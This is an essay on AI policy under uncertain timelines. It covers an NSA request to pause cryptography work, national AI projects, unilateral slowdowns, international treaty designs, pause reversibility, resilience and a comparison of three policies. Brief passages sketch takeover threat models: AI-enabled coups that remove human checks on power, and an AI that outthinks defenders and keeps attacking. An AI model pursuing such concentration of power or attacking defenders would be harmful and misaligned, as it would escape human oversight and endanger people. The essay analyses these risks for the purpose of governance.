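Officials can also ask a company to stop doing something. In late 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, The New York Times reported on 3 December. The NSA also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

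VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had told the government their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement on 5 December that announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had done what the government asked. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports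 and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

A request like this can work within days because nobody has to draft or vote on anything. It can also cover unreleased models, which most AI laws handle badly. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines such models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several, which makes the arrangement resemble "a secret regulatory regime".

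But secrecy makes it impossible to judge how well this works. Outsiders can't tell which models the administration held back or why, and a company that thinks an official has treated it unfairly has no obvious way to appeal. A company can also refuse unless the official can threaten it, and the threat may be illegal. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce private parties into suppressing speech, and publishing mathematics is arguably speech.

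Until 1996, the US government treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, but the software spread around the world anyway. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. A pause could still be useful if it gives banks and governments a few more months to replace old encryption.

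### Taking over

In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast that the US government would start some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that no start-up could handle superintelligence, partly because start-ups couldn't protect their secrets from China. He suggested that the companies could agree, more or less voluntarily, to work under government direction as defence contractors do, without being formally nationalised.

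By December 2026 no such project existed. The leading developers were still in the private sector, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But Aschenbrenner was right that security officials would become much more involved. The NSA was examining unreleased models, the Commerce Department had briefly forced two of Anthropic's models offline, and Trump had chosen the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Task Force". The forecast has two years left, so it is too early to call it wrong.

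A government can take legal control of an industry quickly if the law allows it. Woodrow Wilson took over the American railways in December 1917, two days after announcing that he would, under a law Congress had passed the year before. Harry Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 without such a law, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks.

Building something secure takes far longer. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in the summer of 1942 and tested a bomb about three years later. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving the supply chain for a national AI project to the United States would also take years, and that foreign components could be secretly built to allow surveillance or sabotage. In the simple model of arrival times, a three-year project would be ready before transformative AI in 19% of cases if the median is 15 months,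 and in 66% if it is 60 months. The government could take over the existing laboratories sooner, but it would inherit their security problems.

The main objection to a government project is that it could concentrate power. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to replace those people would remove this check, so a small group could seize or keep power with little help. A single national project would put the most capable AI under the people who already command the army, and would end the competition that now lets one company expose or restrain another.

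Power could also become concentrated if governments leave AI to companies. The AI Futures Project warns in *AI 2040* that even if a company made superintelligence safe, a tiny group or a single person could end up controlling all of it. But a government can at least stop a company, whereas a government with superintelligence might answer to nobody. A national project would therefore need courts, legislators and probably other countries to watch it from the start, and a secret project would exclude them.

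### How long could one country slow down alone?

A government that controlled its own developers could slow them down, but only until foreign ones caught up. Estimates of how long that would take vary, partly because they measure different things:

- Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models on sale in early December. It is the best model whose weights anyone can download. The best American model of this kind, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six months.
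- Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a longer gap for hacking skills.
- Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind.

The first two estimates compare only released models, so the gap to the strongest unreleased American ones may be larger.

Suppose the United States has a lead of $g$ months and slows its developers to a fraction $s$ of their normal pace, while China continues at the old American pace. China catches up after $T$ months, where

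$$T = \frac{g}{1-s}, \qquad \text{and the delay gained is } (1-s)T = g.$$

The government can delay American AI by no more than the length of its lead before the lead is gone, however it spreads out the slowdown. A complete stop uses up a six-month lead in six months. At half speed the lead lasts twelve months, but American AI advances by six months' worth in that time, so the delay is still six months.

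If chip controls halved China's pace, a complete American stop would gain $2g$ months, and the United States could go at half speed indefinitely without losing its lead. The last column below gives the chance that an ordinary California law would be in time, calculated as before with the 15-month median. Without any delay, that chance is 55%.

| American lead | Delay if China keeps its pace | Delay from a full stop if China's pace halves | Chance that the law is in time if China keeps its pace |
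|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 63% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 72% |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 95% |

The real limit could be looser or tighter than this. Chinese developers learn partly from American models, including by training on their outputs, so their progress might slow if the Americans stopped. But if someone stole the weights of an American model, the lead would disappear at once.

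A slowdown by one country could therefore give a legislature time to finish a law, but it could not provide the many years that Lifland thinks alignment needs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if China stopped too but no other country did, the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. A longer slowdown would need almost every country with advanced chips to take part.

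### Two plans for an agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the full text of a possible treaty. The institute thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. On 9 July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a different proposal, Plan A, as a story about the years up to 2040. In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call it a recommendation, not a prediction.

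| | Plan A | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Build superintelligence slowly, around 2040 | Prevent superintelligence until it is safe, possibly for decades |
| What it limits | How capable AI may be, with a ceiling that rises over time | Training runs, and research that makes general AI more capable |
| How countries check | Each audits the other's data centres, and AI research is public | Inspectors in data centres, chip registers, interviews with researchers and spying |
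| What happens on breach | The rival can destroy computing power built since the deal | Sanctions, then sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |

Both plans depend on finding the chips. Under Plan A, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records and electricity use, and move them to data centres that both countries could inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of the chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

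That calculation depends on how fast software improves. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, then in under four years 1.5% of today's chips could do what all of them can do now. A secret programme would get many of those improvements from public research. But the inspected projects would benefit too, so the secret one might still be far behind.

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above $10^{24}$ operations, which is less than DeepSeek-V3 needed, and require approval for runs above $10^{22}$. Anyone with a connected cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to register all such clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ operations, so a hidden cluster of that size would need about two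 years to reach the banned level.

The research ban is the most intrusive part, but the training limit would not last without it. If research made training three times more efficient each year, a run of $10^{24}$ operations could achieve after about four years what one of $10^{26}$ achieves now. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, which makes such monitoring conceivable, though many more people know enough to contribute to the research.

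If a country suspected cheating, it could demand an explanation within five days and ask for an inspection, which would have to begin within 24 hours of approval. But an executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block a surprise inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on the inspectors already in declared data centres, on whistleblowers and on its own spies.

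A country that cheated would first face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. If that failed, other members could sabotage or bomb its data centres, and the treaty would ask everyone not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A nuclear power would be unlikely to keep to that clause if someone bombed it. The threat would work better against smaller countries such as Iran, whose nuclear sites Israel and the United States struck in June 2025.

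Plan A tries to avoid this by making punishment possible without a war. Each side could hold switches that disable the other's new computers, or both could build their data centres in third countries. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* gives the example of American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, which the other side could destroy without killing anyone. The same summary estimates that the first verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that verification would later cost 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data centre, so politics is a much bigger obstacle than money.

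### How long do such agreements take?

Arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, or later Russia, are the closest precedent. The months in the table below are counted from the start of talks, and the last two columns use the simple model again.

| Agreement | Talks began | Months to signature | Months to entry into force | In time if the median is 15 months | In time if it is 60 |
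|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty (final talks only) | July 1963 | 1 | 3 | 87% | 97% |
| New START | May 2009 | 11 | 21 | 38% | 78% |
| SALT I | November 1969 | 30 | 35 | 20% | 67% |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | 72 | 78 | 3% | 41% |
| START I | June 1982 | 109 | 149 | 0.1% | 18% |

The treaties that governments negotiated quickly built on earlier work. Diplomats had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958, and they finished quickly in 1963 by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. The Cuban missile crisis had also frightened the American and Soviet governments nine months earlier. New START drew on much of what inspectors had learned under START I.

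Negotiators of an AI agreement would have less existing monitoring technology to reuse. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, and *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology Plan A needs would take one to two years to develop. Governments could start building it today without agreeing on anything else. That may be the most useful step available, because otherwise a crisis could make governments willing to reach a deal before anyone could check compliance.

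In the AI Futures Project's story, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, which would be too late under the group's own November forecast.

### What the diplomats have done so far

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the United States and China. By September, worries about catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the meeting, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

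The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

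A channel for the two governments to discuss AI incidents could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and preliminary talks can lead to limits, as they did with SALT I. But neither government has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

The two sides also want different things from a deal. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib and Goldstein want the United States to be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. Plan A instead offers China a tie, which the AI Futures Project thinks China would like because it is currently losing. If China is losing, a tie requires the United States to give up its lead, which American politicians may find hard to defend. Chip controls give the United States something to trade for a deal, provided it doesn't relax them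 first.

Voters might support a slowdown more than their leaders expect. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. The poll didn't measure whether respondents would accept a treaty that let China catch up.

On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). UN members can work that fast. In 2017 they took less than four months to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no country with nuclear weapons joined. An AI framework would have the same weakness if the United States and China stayed out. Even then, it could settle definitions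 and inspection methods for them to adopt later.

### Could a pause ever end?

Some critics fear that an agreement to halt AI training would be hard to reverse. AI companies borrow and raise enormous sums because investors expect better models. If governments halted training, investors might leave, chip makers might cancel factories, and researchers might move to other fields. Voters would get used to the ban, and any politician who proposed lifting it would take the blame for whatever went wrong. Most countries that banned human cloning, for example, show no sign of lifting the ban.

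The draft treaty gives this worry some support. Its executive council can relax the limits only by consensus, so either China or the United States could keep the ban in place by itself. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters. Scher and colleagues chose these rules because they think lifting the ban too early could be fatal.

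Some past research pauses were temporary. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California, seven months later, and a large industry followed. The US government also stopped funding certain risky virus experiments in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. But those pauses were narrow, and scientists could do other work in the meantime. A halt to all frontier training would affect far more money and people.

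Both plans would let companies keep selling existing AI, so data centres would still earn money and some staff would stay. Plan A would also raise the capability ceiling on a schedule, which gives investors a reason to wait. Its designers want to finish the hard safety research within a decade or two because agreements tend not to last. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years and that New START expired in 2026.

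A common argument against pausing now is that governments can pause only once, so they should wait until AI is more dangerous. *AI pause the case for ASAP* argues instead that pausing now would make a later pause much more likely, because it would show people that it can be done. It adds that stopping takes time, so nobody can stop AI at the exact moment it becomes necessary. The second point seems stronger, because even the draft treaty's first step, counting the chips, would take four months after the treaty came into force.

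## Which policies make sense when the date is uncertain?

Legislators and campaigners have to choose policies before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive, so they need to know how badly each policy would do if the forecast behind it is wrong. A policy that suits an arrival in 2028 may be a serious mistake if transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040, while one designed for 2040 may come too late if it arrives in 2028.

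### Planning for a single year

Jurkovic, whose median date for superintelligence is early 2028, draws a drastic conclusion from it. Unless the leading company works out how to align its AI while that AI is rapidly improving itself, avoiding a catastrophe will often require a sharp slowdown or a pause within the next 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks most non-technical people in AI safety are doing work that won't pay off that soon. They should probably switch to one of three things:

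- persuading the companies to slow down without waiting for governments
- getting California to impose a slowdown by law or executive order
- lobbying Congress or the Trump administration, if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens in the next six months

Jurkovic would have outside technical experts measure how much AI research AI systems are doing and how companies divide their computing power, because a pause would depend on these measurements. Some researchers should still work on alignment in case superintelligence arrives soon anyway.

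The legislators behind three state laws on frontier AI also think the companies have to act. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, they called coordinated efforts to slow frontier AI development "likely the only mechanisms" that could prevent a catastrophe, and asked developers to agree on a framework immediately. Politicians rarely suggest that their own laws are not enough, so the letter lends some support to Jurkovic's first route.

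California may offer more to a newcomer. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) cites Jurkovic's estimate that the equivalent of only 15 full-time people work on AI safety legislation there. Moses also lists the state budget as a fast route that gets little attention. The legislature must pass a budget by 15 June, and bills attached to it need only an ordinary majority and take effect at once. Legislators often use these bills for policies that have little to do with the budget.

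A bill from state senator Josh Becker will test the California route. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from 1 April 2027 the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier research. It would also bar them from using a model to automate that research for a set period after the model's last change. It would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model above $10^{25}$ operations. To take effect in April, it would probably have to pass as an urgency statute within four months. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors.

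Professional forecasters doubt that any of these routes will gain much time. In *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, Oscar reports that a Swift Centre panel gave a 19% chance that deliberate slowing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI (AI that can do all white-collar work) by a year or more. Oscar estimates that the panel's full forecast makes the AI Futures Project's median date seven to nine months later. These figures don't show how much difference an extra campaigner would make, which is what Jurkovic's readers have to decide.

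The plan for Washington would be hard to carry out because nobody has defined what would make an incident ten times as severe as one that injured no one. Lobbyists who started after the incident would also be late, so somebody would have to do much of the thinking beforehand, as with the PATRIOT Act, knowing that they may never use it.

### Is it safe to ignore the later dates?

If Jurkovic's median is right, there is still an even chance that superintelligence arrives after that date, so a short median alone can't justify neglecting slower work. Jurkovic's argument also depends on quick work achieving much more than slow work, or on slow work being much less likely to be finished in time.

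In the simple model of arrival times, with a median of 15 months, a project that takes nine months is ready in time in 66% of cases, one that takes two years in 33%, and one that takes four years in 11%. The two-year project is still the better choice if it would do more than twice as much good as the nine-month one, while the four-year project would have to do more than six times as much.

Those thresholds fall if the forecast itself is in doubt. For someone who thinks medians of 15 and 60 months are equally plausible, the two-year project has to do only 1.4 times as much good as the nine-month one, and the four-year project 2.3 times. Some doubt seems wise, because Jurkovic's own median for AGI moved two years earlier between February and November 2026. Todd found that most forecasters had recently expected slower progress than occurred, which is a good reason to give the early dates extra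 weight, but not to drop the later ones.

*The Game Board has been Flipped* makes a more modest case for focusing on short timelines. It argues that even a 30% chance of AGI within four years could make such scenarios a top priority, because they come first and preparing for them often takes little away from preparing for later ones. The argument is persuasive for policies such as whistleblower protection, which are useful on any timeline, but it doesn't settle how to choose between policies that compete for the same staff or votes.

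Quick and slow work also depend on each other. If campaigners won a 12-month delay, the two-year project's chance of being ready would rise from 33% to 57%. But the delay would be much less useful if nobody had started preparing the inspectors, tests and institutions needed to use it, so some people have to do the slow work even if Jurkovic's plan succeeds.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance that AI will be able to take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than 2027 allows, as well as plans that assume the crucial events will happen in 2027 and have no fallback if they don't. According to Lifland, the AI Futures Project has a different kind of fallback for its proposed pause, which is to resume research as slowly as possible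 without losing to China if China seemed determined to race.

A strict one-year deadline would rule out most work on the next presidential election. Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, told 80,000 Hours that 2028 could be the most important presidential election in history, whether timelines are short or long. If the median forecast for superintelligence is 15 months away, there is about a 31% chance that the winner takes office before it arrives. That chance is too high to ignore because the winner would have so much power over what happens next.

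Jurkovic is mainly advising individuals, who can each do only one or two jobs. A government can draft an emergency law and hire testers at the same time, so it has less reason to plan for only one date.

### Reform and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend much of the work that a one-year deadline would leave out. They have founded a research organisation, STABL, to study how institutions can adapt to advanced AI. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want a broad range of defences that still work when dangerous abilities spread. They think resilience is the most neglected of these.

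Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions as well as protect them. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years. Optimists about superintelligence tend to overlook the trials, while sceptics tend to treat them as a fixed limit. Kapoor and colleagues would ask how to make drug testing faster, perhaps partly by computer simulation, and how to redesign the agencies that approve drugs. A government that followed this advice would speed up some regulation instead of adding more.

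Two people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 could still want very different policies if they disagree about how quickly it will change the physical world. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that many people who don't worry much about extinction expect AGI soon but think this change will take a long time. Cotra measures the speed of change by how many years of normal progress fields such as batteries and robotics would make each year once AI could do all the intellectual work in them. If they would make two, a law that takes two years to pass would face four years' worth of change, which legislatures have coped with before. If they would make 20, the law would face 40 years' worth.

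STABL's first tests somewhat support the slower view. When AI agents were asked to do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers they wrote. This result is compatible with METR's evidence of rapid progress on checkable tasks.

Resilience is a society's ability to withstand harm, limit it and recover. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. They didn't need to know who had attacked them, and manual controls would have worked just as well if the attacker had been an AI.

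The times below are rough estimates of how soon such measures could help.

| Measure | What it limits | How soon it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Fix software flaws that AI finds | Cyberattacks | Days to months |
| Keep manual controls and practise using them | Failures of power, water and hospitals | Weeks where the controls still exist, years where they don't |
| Screen orders for synthetic DNA | Engineered viruses | Months to a year |
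| Improve ventilation and vaccine production | Any epidemic | Several years |
| Replace old encryption | Theft of secrets | Around ten years |

The last two would come too late on the shortest forecasts. In 2022, for example, the US government set 2035 as its goal for protecting its systems against quantum computers. The fastest measures fit within Jurkovic's deadline, although they wouldn't slow AI down.

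Governments may also have to act just to stop resilience from falling. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that AI is becoming integral to American critical infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks. If utilities stop training people to work without AI, they may lose the kind of backup that helped Ukraine. Requiring utilities to maintain that backup would be cheap, and worthwhile even if AI progress stalled.

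Resilience works best when a disaster leaves enough people and equipment unharmed to repair the damage. It would help much less against the danger that worries Jurkovic most, an AI that can outthink the defenders and keep attacking. So it is a poor substitute for slowing frontier AI development if superintelligence is a year away and nobody can align it.

In their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a more ordinary technology. For instance, restricting AI to a few approved companies would leave everyone dependent on the same few systems. Patching software and keeping manual controls don't carry that risk.

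### Is too little regulation worse than too much?

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, AI safety researcher Katja Grace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with those of underregulating it. Grace counts badly designed rules as the same minor kind of harm as overregulation, since they would mostly slow AI by accident. Grace also sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, since people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

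A calculation supports Grace's view of short delays. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, and suppose we count only people alive today. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. Someone who also counted future generations would accept the delay for a smaller cut in risk, because a year is a tiny part of the future.

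The calculation changes if the delay might never end. Let $d$ be the cost of the planned delay, $s$ the chance that it becomes permanent, and $f$ the share of the future's value that a permanent stop would destroy. A policy that cuts the risk of extinction by $\Delta$ is then worthwhile if

$$\Delta > d + sf.$$

If $d$ is 0.7%, the chance of a permanent stop is 5%, and half the future's value is at stake, the policy has to cut the risk by 3.2 percentage points to be worthwhile. In this case, the chance of a permanent stop matters more than the delay.

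wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, thinks that chance is high, because a pause would scare off investors and probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

But a winter could end as computing gets cheaper. If computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost $100 million in about 13 years, even without better algorithms. Some company would probably be willing to pay that. AI development would stop permanently only if governments kept enforcing a ban as breaking it became cheaper.

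Dean Ball, who proposed the private certification scheme described earlier, has a stronger objection. In an interview with Wiblin, he argued that the wrong regulations, adopted too early, could lock society into a brittle and inferior political and economic order. This objection does not depend on doubting the technology, since Ball thinks superintelligence of some form is very likely within 20 years. A law that gave one agency or a few licensed companies control of advanced AI might do such damage without slowing AI at all, so Grace is wrong to treat bad regulation as mostly accidental slowing.

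Ball's objection applies most to policies that give someone a great deal of control over AI, such as a permanent licensing system or a single national project. It applies much less to a short pause that covers every developer, which gives little control, or a duty to report incidents, which gives none. Grace's argument is therefore convincing for measures that legislators can undo, but much less so for measures that create a powerful group with an interest in keeping them.

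Rules that slow only careful developers are another exception. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Grace's comparison works best when rivals slow down too.

### Can weak rules lead to stronger ones?

Someone who wants an international ban on superintelligence may support much weaker rules in the meantime. Mandatory safety testing has a small chance of catching a serious problem before it causes harm. Export controls on chips might ease the pressure to race, and they appeal both to people who want to slow AI and to people who want America to win.

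Weak rules could also prepare for strong ones. A government can't enforce a ban unless it knows who can build advanced AI, which it could learn from reporting requirements. These requirements could also reveal frightening incidents. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the European AI Office about the Hugging Face attack and also announced it publicly. LawAI is not sure that companies will always have to report such incidents to the Office.

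Legislators might also become more willing to regulate after doing it once. Psychologists have described a similar pattern in individuals, called the foot-in-the-door effect, where people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. A 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues found that the effect was small and that many studies showed no effect or the opposite one. Legislatures may also behave differently from volunteers in an experiment.

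The US Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 mainly banned the sale of impure or mislabelled medicines. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Officials could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. The weak 1906 law had given officials an agency and a legal basis for acting, but Congress didn't pass a much stronger one until 1938, in response to the deaths.

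The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 turned out worse. It let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without evidence that they were safe, and it was so hard to use that a court threw out most of a ban on asbestos in 1991. Congress did not thoroughly revise the law until 2016. In the meantime, having a law may have made the problem seem less urgent.

Becker's bill, which came little more than a year after SB 53, is another sign that weak laws on AI don't prevent strong proposals. We can't tell whether SB 53 helped, because the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings came between the two.

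Working on weak rules can also take people away from better projects. An organisation loses almost nothing by publicly endorsing a modest bill, particularly if no stronger bill is competing with it, but spending two years drafting and defending the bill takes time it could have used for something else. On a short timeline, campaigners can't count on a modest law being made strict later, so such a law is worth much effort only if it soon produces useful information or powers.

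### Comparing three policies

The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how these disagreements affect the choice of policy. Suppose a government is considering an emergency power to shut down models, a transparency law and a new agency. The table scores how much each policy would help if transformative AI arrived in one, four or fifteen years. The last column shows the harm each policy would do each year before transformative AI arrives, through lost investment, paperwork or abuse.

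| Policy | Benefit if arrival is in 1 year | In 4 years | In 15 years | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | 10 | 7 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Transparency law | 4 | 6 | 6 | 0.1 |
| New agency | 1 | 9 | 12 | 0.4 |

The emergency power works at once but becomes outdated. The agency achieves little in its first year because it is still hiring. If $p_t$ is the probability of arrival in $t$ years, $B_t$ is the benefit and $c$ is the yearly cost, each policy's expected value is

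$$\sum_t p_t\,(B_t - ct).$$

The next table uses three sets of probabilities. Each lists the probabilities for one, four and fifteen years, in that order. "No cost" is an extreme version of Grace's view, and "double cost" is closer to the view of someone who fears overregulation. The best score in each row is in bold.

| Probabilities | Cost of acting | Emergency power | Transparency law | New agency |
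|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 30%, 10% | None | **8.6** | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | As above | **7.0** | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | Double | **5.3** | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | None | 7.3 | 5.4 | **7.5** |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | As above | 4.1 | 4.8 | **4.9** |
| 30%, 40%, 30% | Double | 0.9 | **4.1** | 2.4 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | None | 6.1 | 5.8 | **10.0** |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | As above | 1.0 | 4.8 | **5.9** |
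| 10%, 30%, 60% | Double | -4.2 | **3.7** | 1.8 |

The transparency law's score varies least, from 3.7 to 5.8, while the emergency power's ranges from -4.2 to 8.6 and the agency's from 1.8 to 10.0. But the law comes first in only two rows, both with double costs. If acting needlessly cost nothing, it would come last in two of the three cases. Someone who accepts Grace's argument therefore has little reason to choose a transparency law just because it is safe.

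The emergency power does better than the other two policies once the chance of arrival in one year passes about 40%, assuming the original costs and a 30% chance of arrival in four years. In the simple model, a median arrival time of 15 months gives a 43% chance of arrival within a year, while a median of 60 months gives 13%. People who disagree about the forecast could therefore rank these policies differently even if they agreed on every other number.

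Governments can adopt more than one of these policies, and the policies reinforce each other. An emergency power is safer if an agency can judge when to use it, and a transparency law gives that agency information. The scores leave out these interactions, so they probably understate the value of starting an agency early alongside the other two policies.

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, and the invented scores here are no more reliable. Still, changing the numbers shows which assumptions matter. Someone who wants the emergency power has to argue that early arrival is likely or that acting needlessly would do little harm, but not necessarily both.

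A government can also reduce a policy's sensitivity by changing its design. Suppose the emergency power expired after five years. In the worst case in the table, where a late arrival is probable and costs are doubled, its score would rise from -4.2 to -1.2. Its score for an arrival in one or four years would stay the same. But an expiry date limits the harm from a mistaken forecast only if legislators let the law lapse. Congress made 16 of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance powers temporary, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.
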